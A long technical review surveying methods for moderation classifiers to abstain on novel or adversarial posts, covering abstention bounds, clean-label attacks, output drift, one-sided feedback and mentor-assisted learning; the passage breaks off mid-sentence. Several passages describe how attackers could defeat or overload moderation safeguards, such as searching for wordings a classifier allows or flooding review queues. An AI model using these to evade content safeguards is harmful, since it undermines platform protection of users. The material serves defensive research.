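Here D is the statistical distance between the training and test data. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each possible item occurs, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no items in common. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of items that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way, and measures how flexible the family is.

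Suppose 10% of a platform's posts are of a kind absent from the training data and the rest have the same distribution as the training data. D is then 0.1. If the loss for abstaining is 0.2, n is 100,000 and d is 10, the first term is 0.02 and the second is about 0.0036, for a total of about 0.024. A classifier that never abstained could be wrong about every new post, for a loss of at least 0.1. Surprisingly, the bound is the same as it would be if the system had a list of exactly which posts were new, which it never gets.

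Statistical distance can exaggerate the danger. If political posts go from half of the traffic to all of it during an election, D is 0.5 and the first term is 0.1. But such posts were already half of the training data, so the classifier's error rate can at most double. Kalai and Kanade therefore prove a tighter version of the bound. Its first term applies α only to the amount by which each kind of item's share of the traffic exceeds k times its share of the training data, and its second term is multiplied by k. With k = 2, the first term is zero and the bound is about 0.007.

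Both versions assume that one fixed rule labels the training and test items without noise, and that the family of classifiers contains that rule. In moderation, the first assumption fails when annotators disagree about a joke or the platform changes its policy. The second term also grows with d, which is likely to be large for families as flexible as large neural networks. At d = 1,000,000 the term would be about 364, which is useless as a limit on a loss that can't exceed 1. To decide on a new post, the method swaps it in for one of the test items and solves the whole problem again, which would be slow at a platform's scale. The result is a theorem, with no experiments on images or text.

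Kalai and Kanade name content moderation as a setting where abstaining may incur a much smaller loss than a mistake. They also warn that abstention rates can differ between groups, and that abstaining shouldn't become an excuse for failing to collect representative data. The bound covers average loss over all items, so it can hold even if most of the delays fall on one group of users.

### When an adversary picks the inputs

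The guarantee from Kalai and Kanade also covers an adversary who knows the training data, the classifier and the abstention method, and can replace any number of test items. The correct labels must still follow the true rule. With high probability, the loss is at most α, the loss from abstaining on an item, times the share of items replaced, plus a term almost identical to the earlier one. If the adversary replaces 5% of the posts and α is 0.2, the attack adds at most 0.01 to the bound.

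This works because the method checks whether a decision would be wrong if some classifier that fits the training data were correct, not whether the item looks unusual. An attacker can disguise a post, but if the training data determines how to label the disguised version, the classifier gets it right.

However, the attacker can still cause the platform losses. The bound rises with every replaced item, and an attacker with automated accounts can easily add posts. If a platform with a million ordinary posts receives another million from an attacker, abstentions alone could cause a loss of 200,000 at α = 0.2.

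Heinzler's 2025 master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, uses a model without this penalty and builds on 2023 work by Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty. Items arrive one at a time. In each round, the adversary either injects an item or lets an ordinary one through, and must choose before seeing the ordinary item. It can inject any number of items. The learner then classifies the item or abstains, and afterwards learns the correct label. The learner is penalized for every wrong classification, including those of injected items, but is penalized for abstaining only if the item was ordinary.

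The learner gets no feedback on which items were injected, so it can't calculate its abstention penalty. It still has to keep abstentions on ordinary items to a minimum.

For example, suppose each post has a score from 0 to 1 and is harmful if its score is above some unknown cut-off. After the learner has seen a harmless post at 0.4 and a harmful one at 0.6, the cut-off must lie between them. If the learner had to classify every post, an adversary could cause mistakes indefinitely by sending posts from inside this gap. If it abstains inside the gap instead, it makes no mistakes, and each label it receives there narrows the gap. The adversary's posts can only narrow it faster. The i-th ordinary post falls in the gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier ordinary post on its side, which has a probability of at most 2/i. Among the first million ordinary posts, the learner would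 therefore abstain on at most about 29 on average.

For richer families of classifiers, the guarantees of Goel and colleagues depend on the VC dimension. If the adversary chose every item and the learner couldn't abstain, the guarantees would instead depend on the Littlestone dimension, the length of the longest sequence on which an adversary can force a mistake on every item. For cut-offs on a continuous scale, the VC dimension is 1 but the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

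These results assume that every label is correct. Heinzler also corrects some inaccuracies in the original proofs and extends the approach to random labelling errors, but only for cut-offs on a single scale. When labels can be wrong, a single error could move the learner's gap away from the true cut-off, so the learner needs more evidence before it rules anything out.

The assumption that abstaining on an attacker's post causes no loss fits quite well when the fallback is to hold the post, because holding a spammer's comment harms nobody. It fits badly when the fallback is human review, because a reviewer spends as long on an injected post as on a real one, so an attacker who can't cause any misclassifications can still fill the queue.

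## Training a classifier to predict payoffs

The methods above for novel inputs all add something to the classifier, such as a novelty score or a search for rival classifiers that fit the same data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose a method that needs no such addition in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that a network's outputs on novel inputs often drift towards one predictable answer. If the network predicts payoffs, a developer can sometimes arrange for that answer to be the fallback.

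### The optimal constant solution

The answer is roughly the best single prediction anyone could make without seeing the input. Kang and colleagues call it the optimal constant solution, and define it as the output f that minimises the average training loss

(1/N) × Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label of training item i, N is the number of items and L is the loss. With cross-entropy loss, the solution is the mix of labels in the training data. If 95% of the training posts are harmless, it is "harmless, with probability 95%". With squared error it is the average label.

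The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, then tested them on shifted data such as sketches, corrupted photographs and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main network's outputs tended to be to the optimal constant solution. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

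Networks trained with one of the losses predict both an average and a spread. The spread grew as the inputs became stranger, as it should if predictions drift towards the constant, which has to cover the whole range of labels. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that outputs just get smaller on strange inputs.

The evidence on text is weaker. It comes from Amazon reviews, and the researchers amplified the shift by keeping only misclassified reviews in the shifted set. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average output towards the label mix.

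### Why the outputs drift

Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives by learned weights and then adds a bias, a learned number that is the same for every input. Training fits the weights to patterns in the training items. The features of a novel item match those patterns less well, so the multiplication produces smaller numbers. These numbers shrink further at each layer until the biases determine most of the output, which is then close to the optimal constant solution.

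As an invented example, suppose 5% of a moderation classifier's training posts are harmful and its final bias matches this rate, at −2.94 in log-odds. A plainly harmful post of a familiar kind adds 6, giving a probability of harm of about 96%. If an equally harmful post in an unfamiliar code produces features a tenth as large, it adds only 0.6, and the probability is about 9%.

Kang and colleagues checked both halves of the explanation on rotated handwritten digits and on noisy photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In the later layers, the weighted features shrank as the rotation or noise increased. They also calculated the last layers' output for incoming features of zero and found it was close to the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

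Their proofs cover a simplified network with a single bias at the end. The training items closest to the decision boundary determine that bias, so it approximates the optimal constant solution only if those items have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. Moderation data may not meet this condition, because harmful posts can be rare overall and still make up half of the borderline cases. Predictions might then drift toward a more cautious answer than "harmless", which would be an improvement for moderation.

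*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024), by a separate group, provides some support for the role of the biases. It shows that networks learn the optimal constant solution before they learn to tell inputs apart. The paper proves this for linear networks with bias terms and observes it in convolutional networks. It also finds that correlations in the input data can produce the same early phase without bias terms. However, the experiments concern the start of training and don't test whether a trained network returns to the constant when it meets a novel input.

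### Making the fallback the default

To use the drift, Kang and colleagues train a network to predict the payoff of each action, with one output for each class and one for abstaining. The system takes the action with the highest predicted payoff. Their example uses the same payoffs as the earlier one for Chow's rule: +1 for a right decision, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Accurate predictions on familiar images therefore lead to the same cut-off of 0.8.

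On novel images, the constant takes over. With ten equally common classes, choosing any given class is right a tenth of the time, so its average payoff is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The average payoff for abstaining is 0, so a network whose outputs have drifted all the way will abstain. A network that starts out certain of a class will abstain after only 22% of that drift, because its predicted payoff for the class, which falls from +1 towards −3.5, drops below 0 at that point.

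The researchers tested this on four image datasets. For CIFAR-10, they used corrupted versions of the photographs. For OfficeHome, they trained on product pictures and tested on art, clip art and ordinary photographs. The other two, Living-17 and Non-living-26, kept the same broad classes but used different subclasses in the test. They compared the payoff network with two alternatives:

- a standard classifier, which learns which class is right and takes the likeliest one
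- an "oracle", a classifier whose probabilities they recalibrated on the shifted test images before applying the best threshold for abstaining, which no real system could do in advance

The payoff network, the standard classifier and the oracle earned similar rewards on images like the training data. As the images became less like the training data, the payoff network and the oracle abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never did. The payoff network's lead in reward over the standard classifier grew, and was large compared with the gap between the payoff network and the oracle. The paper presents these results as graphs, without a table of rewards.

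The standard classifier was easy to beat because it had no rule for abstaining. Its outputs should also drift, towards a probability of 0.1 for each of ten classes, so with Chow's threshold of 0.8 it would abstain too once they had drifted far enough. The oracle was the only classifier in the experiment with a threshold. The results show that a system gains a lot from having a fallback and using the payoffs to decide when to take it, but they don't show that predicting payoffs works better than thresholding confidence. Kang and colleagues say that their method probably doesn't beat the best existing ones, and they offer it to demonstrate how the choice of loss affects decisions on novel inputs.

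### When the outputs don't drift

Adversarial inputs did not follow this pattern. The researchers altered handwritten digits with a standard attack that adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error. The network's outputs were further from the constant on these digits than on ordinary ones, and the features were larger at every layer, possibly because the attack finds inputs that align unusually well with the weights. Someone searching for wordings that a payoff network will allow would be doing something similar, since the search would favour posts with a high predicted payoff for "allow".

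The pattern can also fail without an adversary. When the researchers blurred the faces in photographs, the predictions of a network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the constant. When they added speckled noise, the network predicted higher and higher ages. They suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A moderation classifier could make the same kind of mistake with a harmless post in an unfamiliar dialect if the dialect contained many words that the classifier associates with abuse.

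*Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a classifier's probabilities are bounded because they must add up to 1, and that normalisation layers also bound a network's internal values. Without such constraints, outputs can diverge as inputs get stranger. Predicted payoffs don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a payoff network lacks the first constraint, although the ones Kang and colleagues tested did drift towards the constant.

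It is also unclear how far an input must be from the training data for the drift to be strong. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built an alarm for models of tabular data that relies on predictions becoming uncertain under severe shift. Their proof that the alarm's signal separates shifted from ordinary data covers only very distant inputs, and none of the ten benchmarks they checked met its condition. The effect behind the proof still appeared on nine of them, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. However, much novel content in moderation is a familiar harm in a new form, which may be too close to the training data to cause strong drift.

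An earlier workshop version of the payoff paper was titled *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*. The final title replaced "cautiously" with "predictably", which is the safer claim because drifting toward the constant is cautious only when the constant is a cautious output.

### Where a moderation classifier would drift

The payoff experiment appears to have no published replication and no test on moderation data. The calculations here are therefore illustrative, and they assume that outputs drift all the way to the constant.

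Suppose that allowing a harmless post earns +1, allowing a harmful one earns −M and the fallback earns 0. If π is the prevalence of harm in the training data, the average payoff for allowing is

(1 − π) − πM

This is positive whenever π is below 1/(1 + M). With M = 4, the same penalty as in the image experiments, and a prevalence of 5%, the average is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. A network that drifts towards this constant will allow novel posts. At this prevalence, it will default to the fallback only if M is above 19.

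| Prevalence in training data | Average payoff for allowing at M = 4 | Fallback becomes the default when M is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 9 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 19 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 999 |

Allowing becomes the default because harmless posts are much more common than harmful ones, not because there are only two classes. If the two were equally common and blocking had the same payoffs as allowing (+1 and −4), both actions would average −1.5 and the network would abstain.

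A partial drift could be safer than a complete one. At a prevalence of 5%, the average payoff is 0.05 − 3.80 = −3.75 for blocking and 0.75 for allowing. Suppose that a harmful post, written in a familiar way, would get predicted payoffs of +1 for blocking and −4 for allowing. Suppose also that stranger wording moves both predictions towards their averages at the same rate. The system blocks the post until the drift is 21% complete, then uses the fallback until it is 84% complete, and after that allows it. A harmful post that looked harmless from the start would never reach the fallback. A predicted payoff of 0.75 for allowing would not look odd to anyone monitoring the output either. *Exactness at Inference* argues that, for constants in general, a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than one that is visibly out of range.

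When the drift is complete, the system treats every novel post as if it were the average training post. The default is therefore the action the two-threshold rule would choose for a familiar post whose probability of harm equals the prevalence. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) gives a general form of the condition for the fallback to be the default: the cost of rejecting an item should be no more than the prevalence times the cost of a miss, and no more than the share of normal items times the cost of a false alarm. Otherwise, giving every item the same answer would have a lower expected cost than rejecting. With the earlier costs of 10 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for the fallback, the default would be the fallback at a prevalence of 5% and allowing the post at 1%.

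Payoffs based on users' ratings make the fallback even less likely to be the default. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) asked social media users to rate decisions about hateful and harmless tweets from −100 to 100. The average ratings were 36.3 for leaving a harmless tweet alone, 18.2 for flagging a hateful one, −28.1 for missing a hateful one, −16.7 for flagging a harmless one and −4.8 for handing the decision to a person. With these payoffs, allowing everything beats the fallback when fewer than 64% of tweets are hateful, and flagging everything beats it when more than 34% are, so the fallback is never the default. If correct decisions have a payoff of zero, the fallback becomes the default at some rates of hateful tweets, all above 17%.

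An operator could try to change the default by training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts. With payoffs of +1 and −4, novel posts would then tend to go to the fallback. But if 5% of live posts are harmful, a network trained on balanced data would also overestimate the probability of harm for familiar posts. The system would stop allowing them at a true probability of 1.3% instead of 20%, and start blocking them at 17% instead of 80%. The operator could correct the predictions for the true prevalence, but that would also change the default back to "allow". Raising M above 19 has a similar side effect, because the system would then send every familiar post with more than a 5% chance of harm to the fallback, or block it.

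The nearest measurement from real moderation models is in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which tested six guard models on a prompt consisting of a single space. The probability they gave to "safe" ranged from 29.4% for one version of Aegis-Guard to 99.5% for WildGuard. With payoffs of +1 and −4, three of the six would allow this prompt and three would use the fallback. A blank prompt is harmless, so a high probability is correct, and the result is little evidence of how a model would treat a long message in an unfamiliar code. Still, the spread suggests that guard models have quite different defaults, and that an operator should check a model's default before relying on it.

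Liu and colleagues also tested contextual calibration. This method divides a model's probabilities by those it gives for a blank input, which makes the default an even split. It reduced the average calibration error on prompts for five of the six models, mostly slightly, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Like balanced training data, it also changes the scores of familiar items.

### Changing the default in a language model

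Kang and a partly different group later studied the same drift in language models in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, which means they trained it further on a specific task. On unfamiliar questions, the fine-tuned model's answers drifted towards the best constant for the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples alone, not for the whole fine-tuning set. This may offer a way to change the default for novel posts without changing so much else.

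In one experiment, the right answers to multiple-choice questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar topics but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C.

Changing the payoff for abstaining also had the expected effect. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, with +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, but increasingly abstained when abstaining earned 0. A random guess among four options averages −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training and evaluation also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

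In the test closest to moderation, reward models, which score another model's answers, had to judge whether an answer was factually correct. Half of the answers in the familiar fine-tuning examples were correct. If the answers in the unfamiliar examples were all correct, the reward model drifted towards rating unfamiliar answers as correct, and if they were all false, towards rating them as false.

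If guard models behave in the same way, the prevalence that matters is the share of harmful items among the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. A developer could raise that share by adding harmful examples of unfamiliar kinds. Suppose 30% of the unfamiliar examples were harmful, while the overall prevalence stayed close to 5%. At M = 4, the average payoff for allowing an unfamiliar post would be 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the classifier would default to the fallback for unfamiliar posts. The thresholds for familiar posts would hardly change.

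The developer would have to know which examples are unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues measured this by testing the model on each question before fine-tuning. When they instead gave the label "I don't know" to the same number of examples regardless of familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Their test questions resembled the fine-tuning questions in style and were unfamiliar only in the knowledge they required. A post about an obscure extremist group might fit that description, but a post in a new code or a prompt built to defeat the classifier would not.

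## Learning where to act when abstaining gives no feedback

A deployed classifier can keep learning if the platform compares its decisions with their outcomes, but the fallback limits this feedback. User reports may show that an allowed post was harmful, whereas if the system holds a post and nobody reviews it, the platform never finds out what would have happened if the post had been allowed. A system that handles every unfamiliar post this way doesn't learn to classify such posts better.

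Researchers call this one-sided feedback apple tasting, because the only way to learn whether an apple is good is to bite it. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) traces the idea to Helmbold and colleagues' work in 1992 and 2000. In the version that *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) describes, the learner gets no feedback when it predicts 0, and its score is its number of mistakes. No single mistake does much harm, so the learner can make a few to gain information. Liaw and Plaut study the harder case in which one mistake can do unlimited damage.

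### The model and its measure of success

In each of T rounds, the system sees an input x, a point in n dimensions. It either abstains, for a payoff of 0, or commits by following an existing classifier, for an average payoff r(x) of at most 1. It observes r(x) plus random noise only when it commits.

Regret, the extra loss compared with the best decision, is here a total over all T rounds:

regret = Σ ( max(r(x), 0) − average payoff of the action taken )

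Committing where r(x) is −5 adds 5 to the regret, and abstaining where r(x) is 0.7 adds 0.7. The aim is sublinear regret, meaning that the total grows more slowly than T, so the average per round falls towards zero.

Three assumptions make learning possible. The first is that r is Lipschitz, meaning the payoffs at two points differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. If L is 2, two posts 0.1 apart differ in payoff by at most 0.2. The second is that committing has a positive payoff at the origin, which represents the most familiar input. An input's distance from the origin then measures its novelty, and committing at distance d can lose at most L × d on average. The third is that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

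Earlier work on learning with a safe fallback generally assumed that the harm in any round was bounded and that the fallback met the safety requirement by a known margin. Liaw and Plaut instead assume a limit on how quickly payoffs can worsen as inputs become more novel.

### Two impossibility results

Standard learning algorithms begin by trying every action at least once. To show why this is dangerous, Liaw and Plaut set r(x) = 1 − L|x|, where |x| is the distance from the origin, and draw inputs from a distribution whose average distance is infinite, such as the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. An algorithm that commits in the first round whatever the input has an expected regret of at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite. Each possible loss is finite, but huge losses are common enough to make the average infinite. The expected regret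 is still infinite if the algorithm first abstains for a fixed number of rounds, or if it commits only with a small fixed probability.

Too much caution can also lead to high regret. Suppose every input is at distance T from the origin and there are two possible payoff functions. In the first case, the classifier works perfectly on novel inputs, so r(x) is always 1. In the second, r(x) is 1 − L|x|, so committing once loses LT − 1. An algorithm that never commits has a regret of T in the first case, and one that ever commits has a regret of at least LT − 1 in the second. Abstaining gives 0 in both cases, so the algorithm gets no evidence about which case it is in until it commits. If the two cases are equally likely, its expected regret is at least the smaller of T/2 and (LT − 1)/2, so regret grows in proportion to T whatever the algorithm does. With 1,000 rounds and L = 1, this lower bound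 is about 500.

### A trusted region divided into bins

The algorithm that Liaw and Plaut propose draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T, and divides it into cubes, or bins, with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). It then applies three rules:

1. If the input is outside the trusted region, abstain.
2. If the input is in a bin that past payoffs have certified as harmful, abstain.
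3. Otherwise commit, and add the observed payoff to the bin's average.

The algorithm certifies a bin as harmful when the bin's average payoff is below zero even after adding two margins, one for random noise and one for how much payoffs can vary within the bin. After that, it never commits in that bin again.

Inside the trusted region, the algorithm commits in every new bin until it has evidence of harm, which is quite a bold policy. For example, take one dimension, L = 1, a noise variance of 1 and 500,000 rounds. The trusted radius is about 13, and there are about 2,100 bins. With a standard constant in the formula, the margin for noise is 10.3/√k after k commits. The algorithm would typically need 2 commits to certify harm in a bin whose average payoff is −10, about 110 for a bin at −1, and about 14,000 for a bin at −0.1, so it would lose about 20, 110 and 1,400 in total before stopping.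 It detects severe harms quickly, but a mild harm can continue for as long as the system runs, because each bin receives only about 240 inputs if inputs are evenly spread.

The radius grows with T because a longer run can absorb a larger single loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is truly irreparable, since any loss becomes tolerable if T is large enough. This is a questionable way to treat the worst harms in moderation, because a post that leads to a death doesn't become more acceptable when the platform handles more posts.

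### The regret bound and the simulations

If σ² measures the noise, the expected regret is at most a constant times

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(|x| ≥ ln T)

The first term covers learning inside the trusted region. Narrower bins separate good inputs from bad ones more precisely but give the algorithm more bins to test, and the chosen side length balances the two. The second term covers inputs outside the region, where each abstention gives up a payoff of at most 1. For any fixed distribution, the share of inputs beyond ln T falls toward zero as T grows, so the total regret is sublinear. The decline can be slow: if the share of inputs beyond a distance R is 1/R, 7% of inputs still fall outside the region after a million rounds.

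Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, with one-dimensional inputs drawn from either a normal distribution with a variance of 5 or a Cauchy distribution. The payoff for committing was either 1 for every input or 1 − |x| for input x. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that keeps trying actions that might still turn out well.

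The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations, and UCB1 did well in three. When the payoff was always 1, caution had no benefit. With normally distributed inputs, extreme values were too rare to do much damage. In the remaining combination, with Cauchy inputs and a payoff of 1 − |x|, UCB1's regret was very high because it committed on extreme inputs.

The algorithm still loses payoff by abstaining when the classifier works everywhere. At 500,000 rounds, about 4.8% of Cauchy inputs are outside the trusted radius, so abstaining on them gives up a total payoff of roughly 24,000, compared with 500,000 for always abstaining. The simulations help illustrate the theory, but they provide little evidence about moderation, where inputs have many more dimensions.

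### Why text embeddings are a problem

As the number of dimensions n grows, the exponent (n+1)/(n+2) approaches 1, and a bound with an exponent of 1 would not guarantee any learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term contributes T^(−1/(n+2)) to the average regret per round. The table shows how many rounds it takes for this contribution to fall to 0.1.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Rounds needed |
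|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.92 | 10¹² |
| 20 | 0.95 | 10²² |
| 768 | 0.999 | 10⁷⁷⁰ |

At the 100 million enforcement attempts a day that Meta once reported, 10¹² rounds would take about 27 years. The logarithms weaken the guarantee further. Even in one dimension, with all constants set to 1, the full first term exceeds T until about 24 million rounds. The algorithm's good results at 500,000 rounds therefore show that it can do much better than its guarantee, at least in easy cases.

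Embeddings with 768 coordinates may vary in far fewer directions. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) defines a dataset's intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of dimensions that can represent its structure without losing significant information. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimated it by generating thousands of variations of a medical text and embedding them in 768 dimensions. The estimates ranged from 10 to 21 for variations written by one language model and from 4 to 32 for those written by another.

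Those figures are still too high for the bound to be useful, except at the very bottom of the range. They also describe variations on single texts, so the posts on a whole platform probably vary in more directions. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future algorithms could exploit a low intrinsic dimension, but their current algorithm divides up the full space. An operator could compress the embeddings first, but that risks placing harmful and harmless posts at the same point.

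### Charging for the fallback

So far, abstaining has had a payoff of 0. If its payoff is instead −c, for some fixed c > 0, committing is better wherever r(x) is above −c, rather than only where it is above 0. At the edge of the original region, r(x) = 0. Payoffs fall by at most L per unit of distance, so every point within c/L of that edge has a payoff of at least −c. The region where committing is worthwhile therefore extends at least c/L further out, and more where payoffs fall more slowly.

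In the simulation with r(x) = 1 − |x|, lowering the payoff for abstaining by 0.5 would move the edge of the region where committing is best from 1 to 1.5. The share of the normally distributed inputs in that region would rise from 35% to 50%. If the payoff for committing fell ten times as steeply, the same reduction would move the edge by only 0.05. The burden that abstaining places on users is therefore a stronger reason to act on more posts when harm rises gradually with novelty than when it rises sharply.

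The algorithm changes only in that it certifies a bin as harmful when the bin's optimistic estimate is below −c. Adding c to every payoff recovers the original problem with a maximum payoff of 1 + c, so the regret is still sublinear. However, each unnecessary abstention outside the trusted region can now lose up to 1 + c in payoff.

Regret also leaves out losses that occur even under the best policy. If the fallback is the right choice for 60% of posts, the best policy has zero regret, but users still lose an average of 0.6c per post. An operator who reports only regret could miss most of the harm that the fallback does to users.

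### Asking a mentor

If the system sends a post to a reviewer instead of holding it, the reviewer's decision shows what the system should have done. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a system that can ask a mentor for help in any round. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the system tries to keep the product of these chances close to the mentor's. It never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. The researchers assume that reusing the mentor's answer for a similar input adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

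By asking a mentor, a system can learn about inputs far from the familiar ones without taking a risk, but this isn't always enough. The researchers prove that if the share of rounds in which the system asks a question falls towards zero, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case, even when the mentor would always avoid it. In their proof, they divide the inputs into many sections and choose the right action for each section independently. The system never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but there are enough of them to make a catastrophe almost inevitable.

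The system can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a simple enough family, such as one with finite VC dimension, provided that the inputs aren't too concentrated. The algorithm mostly follows a weighted choice among the candidate policies. It asks the mentor when the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor, when asked, chose the proposed action, and at random at other times. Both the share of rounds in which it asks and the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor then fall towards zero.

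Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to systems whose actions permanently change the situations they face later. The regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which they call "only barely sublinear" when n is large. With n = 10 dimensions and T = 100 million posts, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the system would send 43% of the posts to a reviewer. They expect that starting with existing labelled data could reduce this a lot. Their method also requires perfect measurements of the distance between inputs, which they compare to having a perfect novelty detector.

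*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes an agent that hands over to a mentor whenever the best outcome it expects falls below a threshold. The agent also hands over at random, less and less often, so that it can keep exploring safely. A platform could similarly send a random sample of its held posts to reviewers, which would give it some feedback on the posts it holds.

In all these designs, the system learns to do about as well as the mentor on the posts it asks about, so it can also learn the mentor's mistakes. The first two designs assume the mentor's answer arrives before the system has to act, whereas real reviewers may take days.

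### Learning from past decisions

A platform can learn from its records instead of experimenting on live posts. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts with a log of past cases, each with its features, the action taken and the outcome. The log never shows what the outcome would have been under the other action.

Their method uses half of the log to find the policy with the best estimated results, along with other policies that do nearly as well. It considers abstaining where these policies disagree with the best one, and uses the other half of the log to choose among the resulting policies. The payoff for abstaining is the average outcome of the two actions plus a small bonus p, rather than a fixed value, so abstaining beats the better action only where the two outcomes differ by less than 2p. If allowing a post would score 0.9 and blocking it 0.3, abstaining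 scores 0.6 + p. This suits a fallback that does about as well as choosing between the two actions at random, but holding a post until nobody wants to read it is much closer to blocking it.

With N records, the regret compared with the best policy that never abstains is at most about

(d × log(N/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p × N × κ²)

where d is the VC dimension of the policies, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and κ is the smallest probability with which the old system took either action on any case. This shrinks in proportion to 1/N, apart from a logarithm, compared with 1/√N when there is no bonus for abstaining.

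Ordinary moderation logs don't satisfy the condition on κ. A classifier with fixed thresholds always takes the same action at a given score, so κ is zero and the bound is infinite. The platform could randomise its decisions to fix this, but at κ = 0.01 it would need roughly 2,500 times as many records as with an even split between the two actions. It would also have to allow at least 1% of the posts it was most confident were harmful.

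Sawarni and colleagues also use the existing policy as the fallback when the new policy abstains. The new policy replaces the existing one only if a test on separate data shows an improvement. In more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, the new policy wrongly passed this test at most 5% of the time. Their method improved on the existing policy more often than competing methods when there were at least 1,000 records, but a simpler method did better with 500 or fewer.

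The researchers prove that abstaining also protects against a limited shift in outcomes, in which familiar kinds of posts have become more or less harmful since the platform collected its data. The proof doesn't cover new kinds of posts, for which the log has no evidence.

### Which assumptions moderation breaks

Liaw and Plaut assume that committing always reveals its payoff, but in moderation it often doesn't. If nobody reports an allowed post, the platform can't tell whether the post was harmless. When the system blocks a harmless post, the platform learns of the mistake only if the author appeals. A bin could therefore build up a good record just because harm goes unreported.

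*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a learner gets labels only for the cases it accepts and its decisions also affect which cases arrive later. In one of its examples, every label the learner can observe after deployment is positive, so the observed data can't show its errors.

Inputs in moderation don't come from a fixed distribution either, because slang changes and attackers adapt. Suppose that, in the one-dimensional example above, a bin has 10,000 commits with an average payoff of 0.5, and an attacker then finds posts in the same bin with a payoff of −10. The algorithm would allow about 620 of them before certifying the bin as harmful, compared with about 2 in a new bin. The opposite change, when a certified bin becomes harmless, is worse for users because the algorithm never commits there again and so gets no feedback showing the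 change.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) lets an adversary choose the input and the correct answer in each round instead of assuming a fixed distribution. But its feedback is always between 0 and 1, so it doesn't deal with catastrophic losses. Liaw and Plaut leave changing inputs to future work.

The Lipschitz assumption fails for posts like Meta's health headlines, where a tiny edit changes the right decision. A very large L would allow such jumps but weaken the guarantee. The algorithm also requires L in advance, and a platform has no obvious way to measure it for kinds of posts it has never seen.

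Measuring novelty as distance from one familiar point is also a simplification, because a platform's training data covers many unrelated topics and languages. Many systems scale every embedding to the same length, which puts all posts at the same distance from the origin. An operator would have to measure novelty another way, such as by distance from the nearest training item, and the proof doesn't cover that.

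Finally, the model links catastrophic losses to novel inputs. On familiar inputs, committing is safe on average, and the noise assumption makes extreme losses very unlikely. A threat that looks like a hundred harmless jokes breaks this assumption, and the algorithm would allow it.

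## Moderation errors after the least confident cases are set aside

Most published tests on moderation data use a simpler approach than the learning methods above. Researchers take a trained classifier, rank its decisions by confidence, set aside the least confident ones and count the errors among the rest.

### Six language models on seven benchmarks

In Safety-Flag, the fullest test of this kind, Hu gave every model the same items, about 200 from each of seven existing benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. BeaverTails covers a broad range of harms in chatbot exchanges, and WildGuard includes prompts written to defeat safeguards. XSTest contains both unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. ToxiGen contains statements about social groups, including hostile ones without slurs. Ethics covers everyday moral judgments, Aegis covers a detailed list of unsafe content, and ToxiChat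 covers offensive dialogue.

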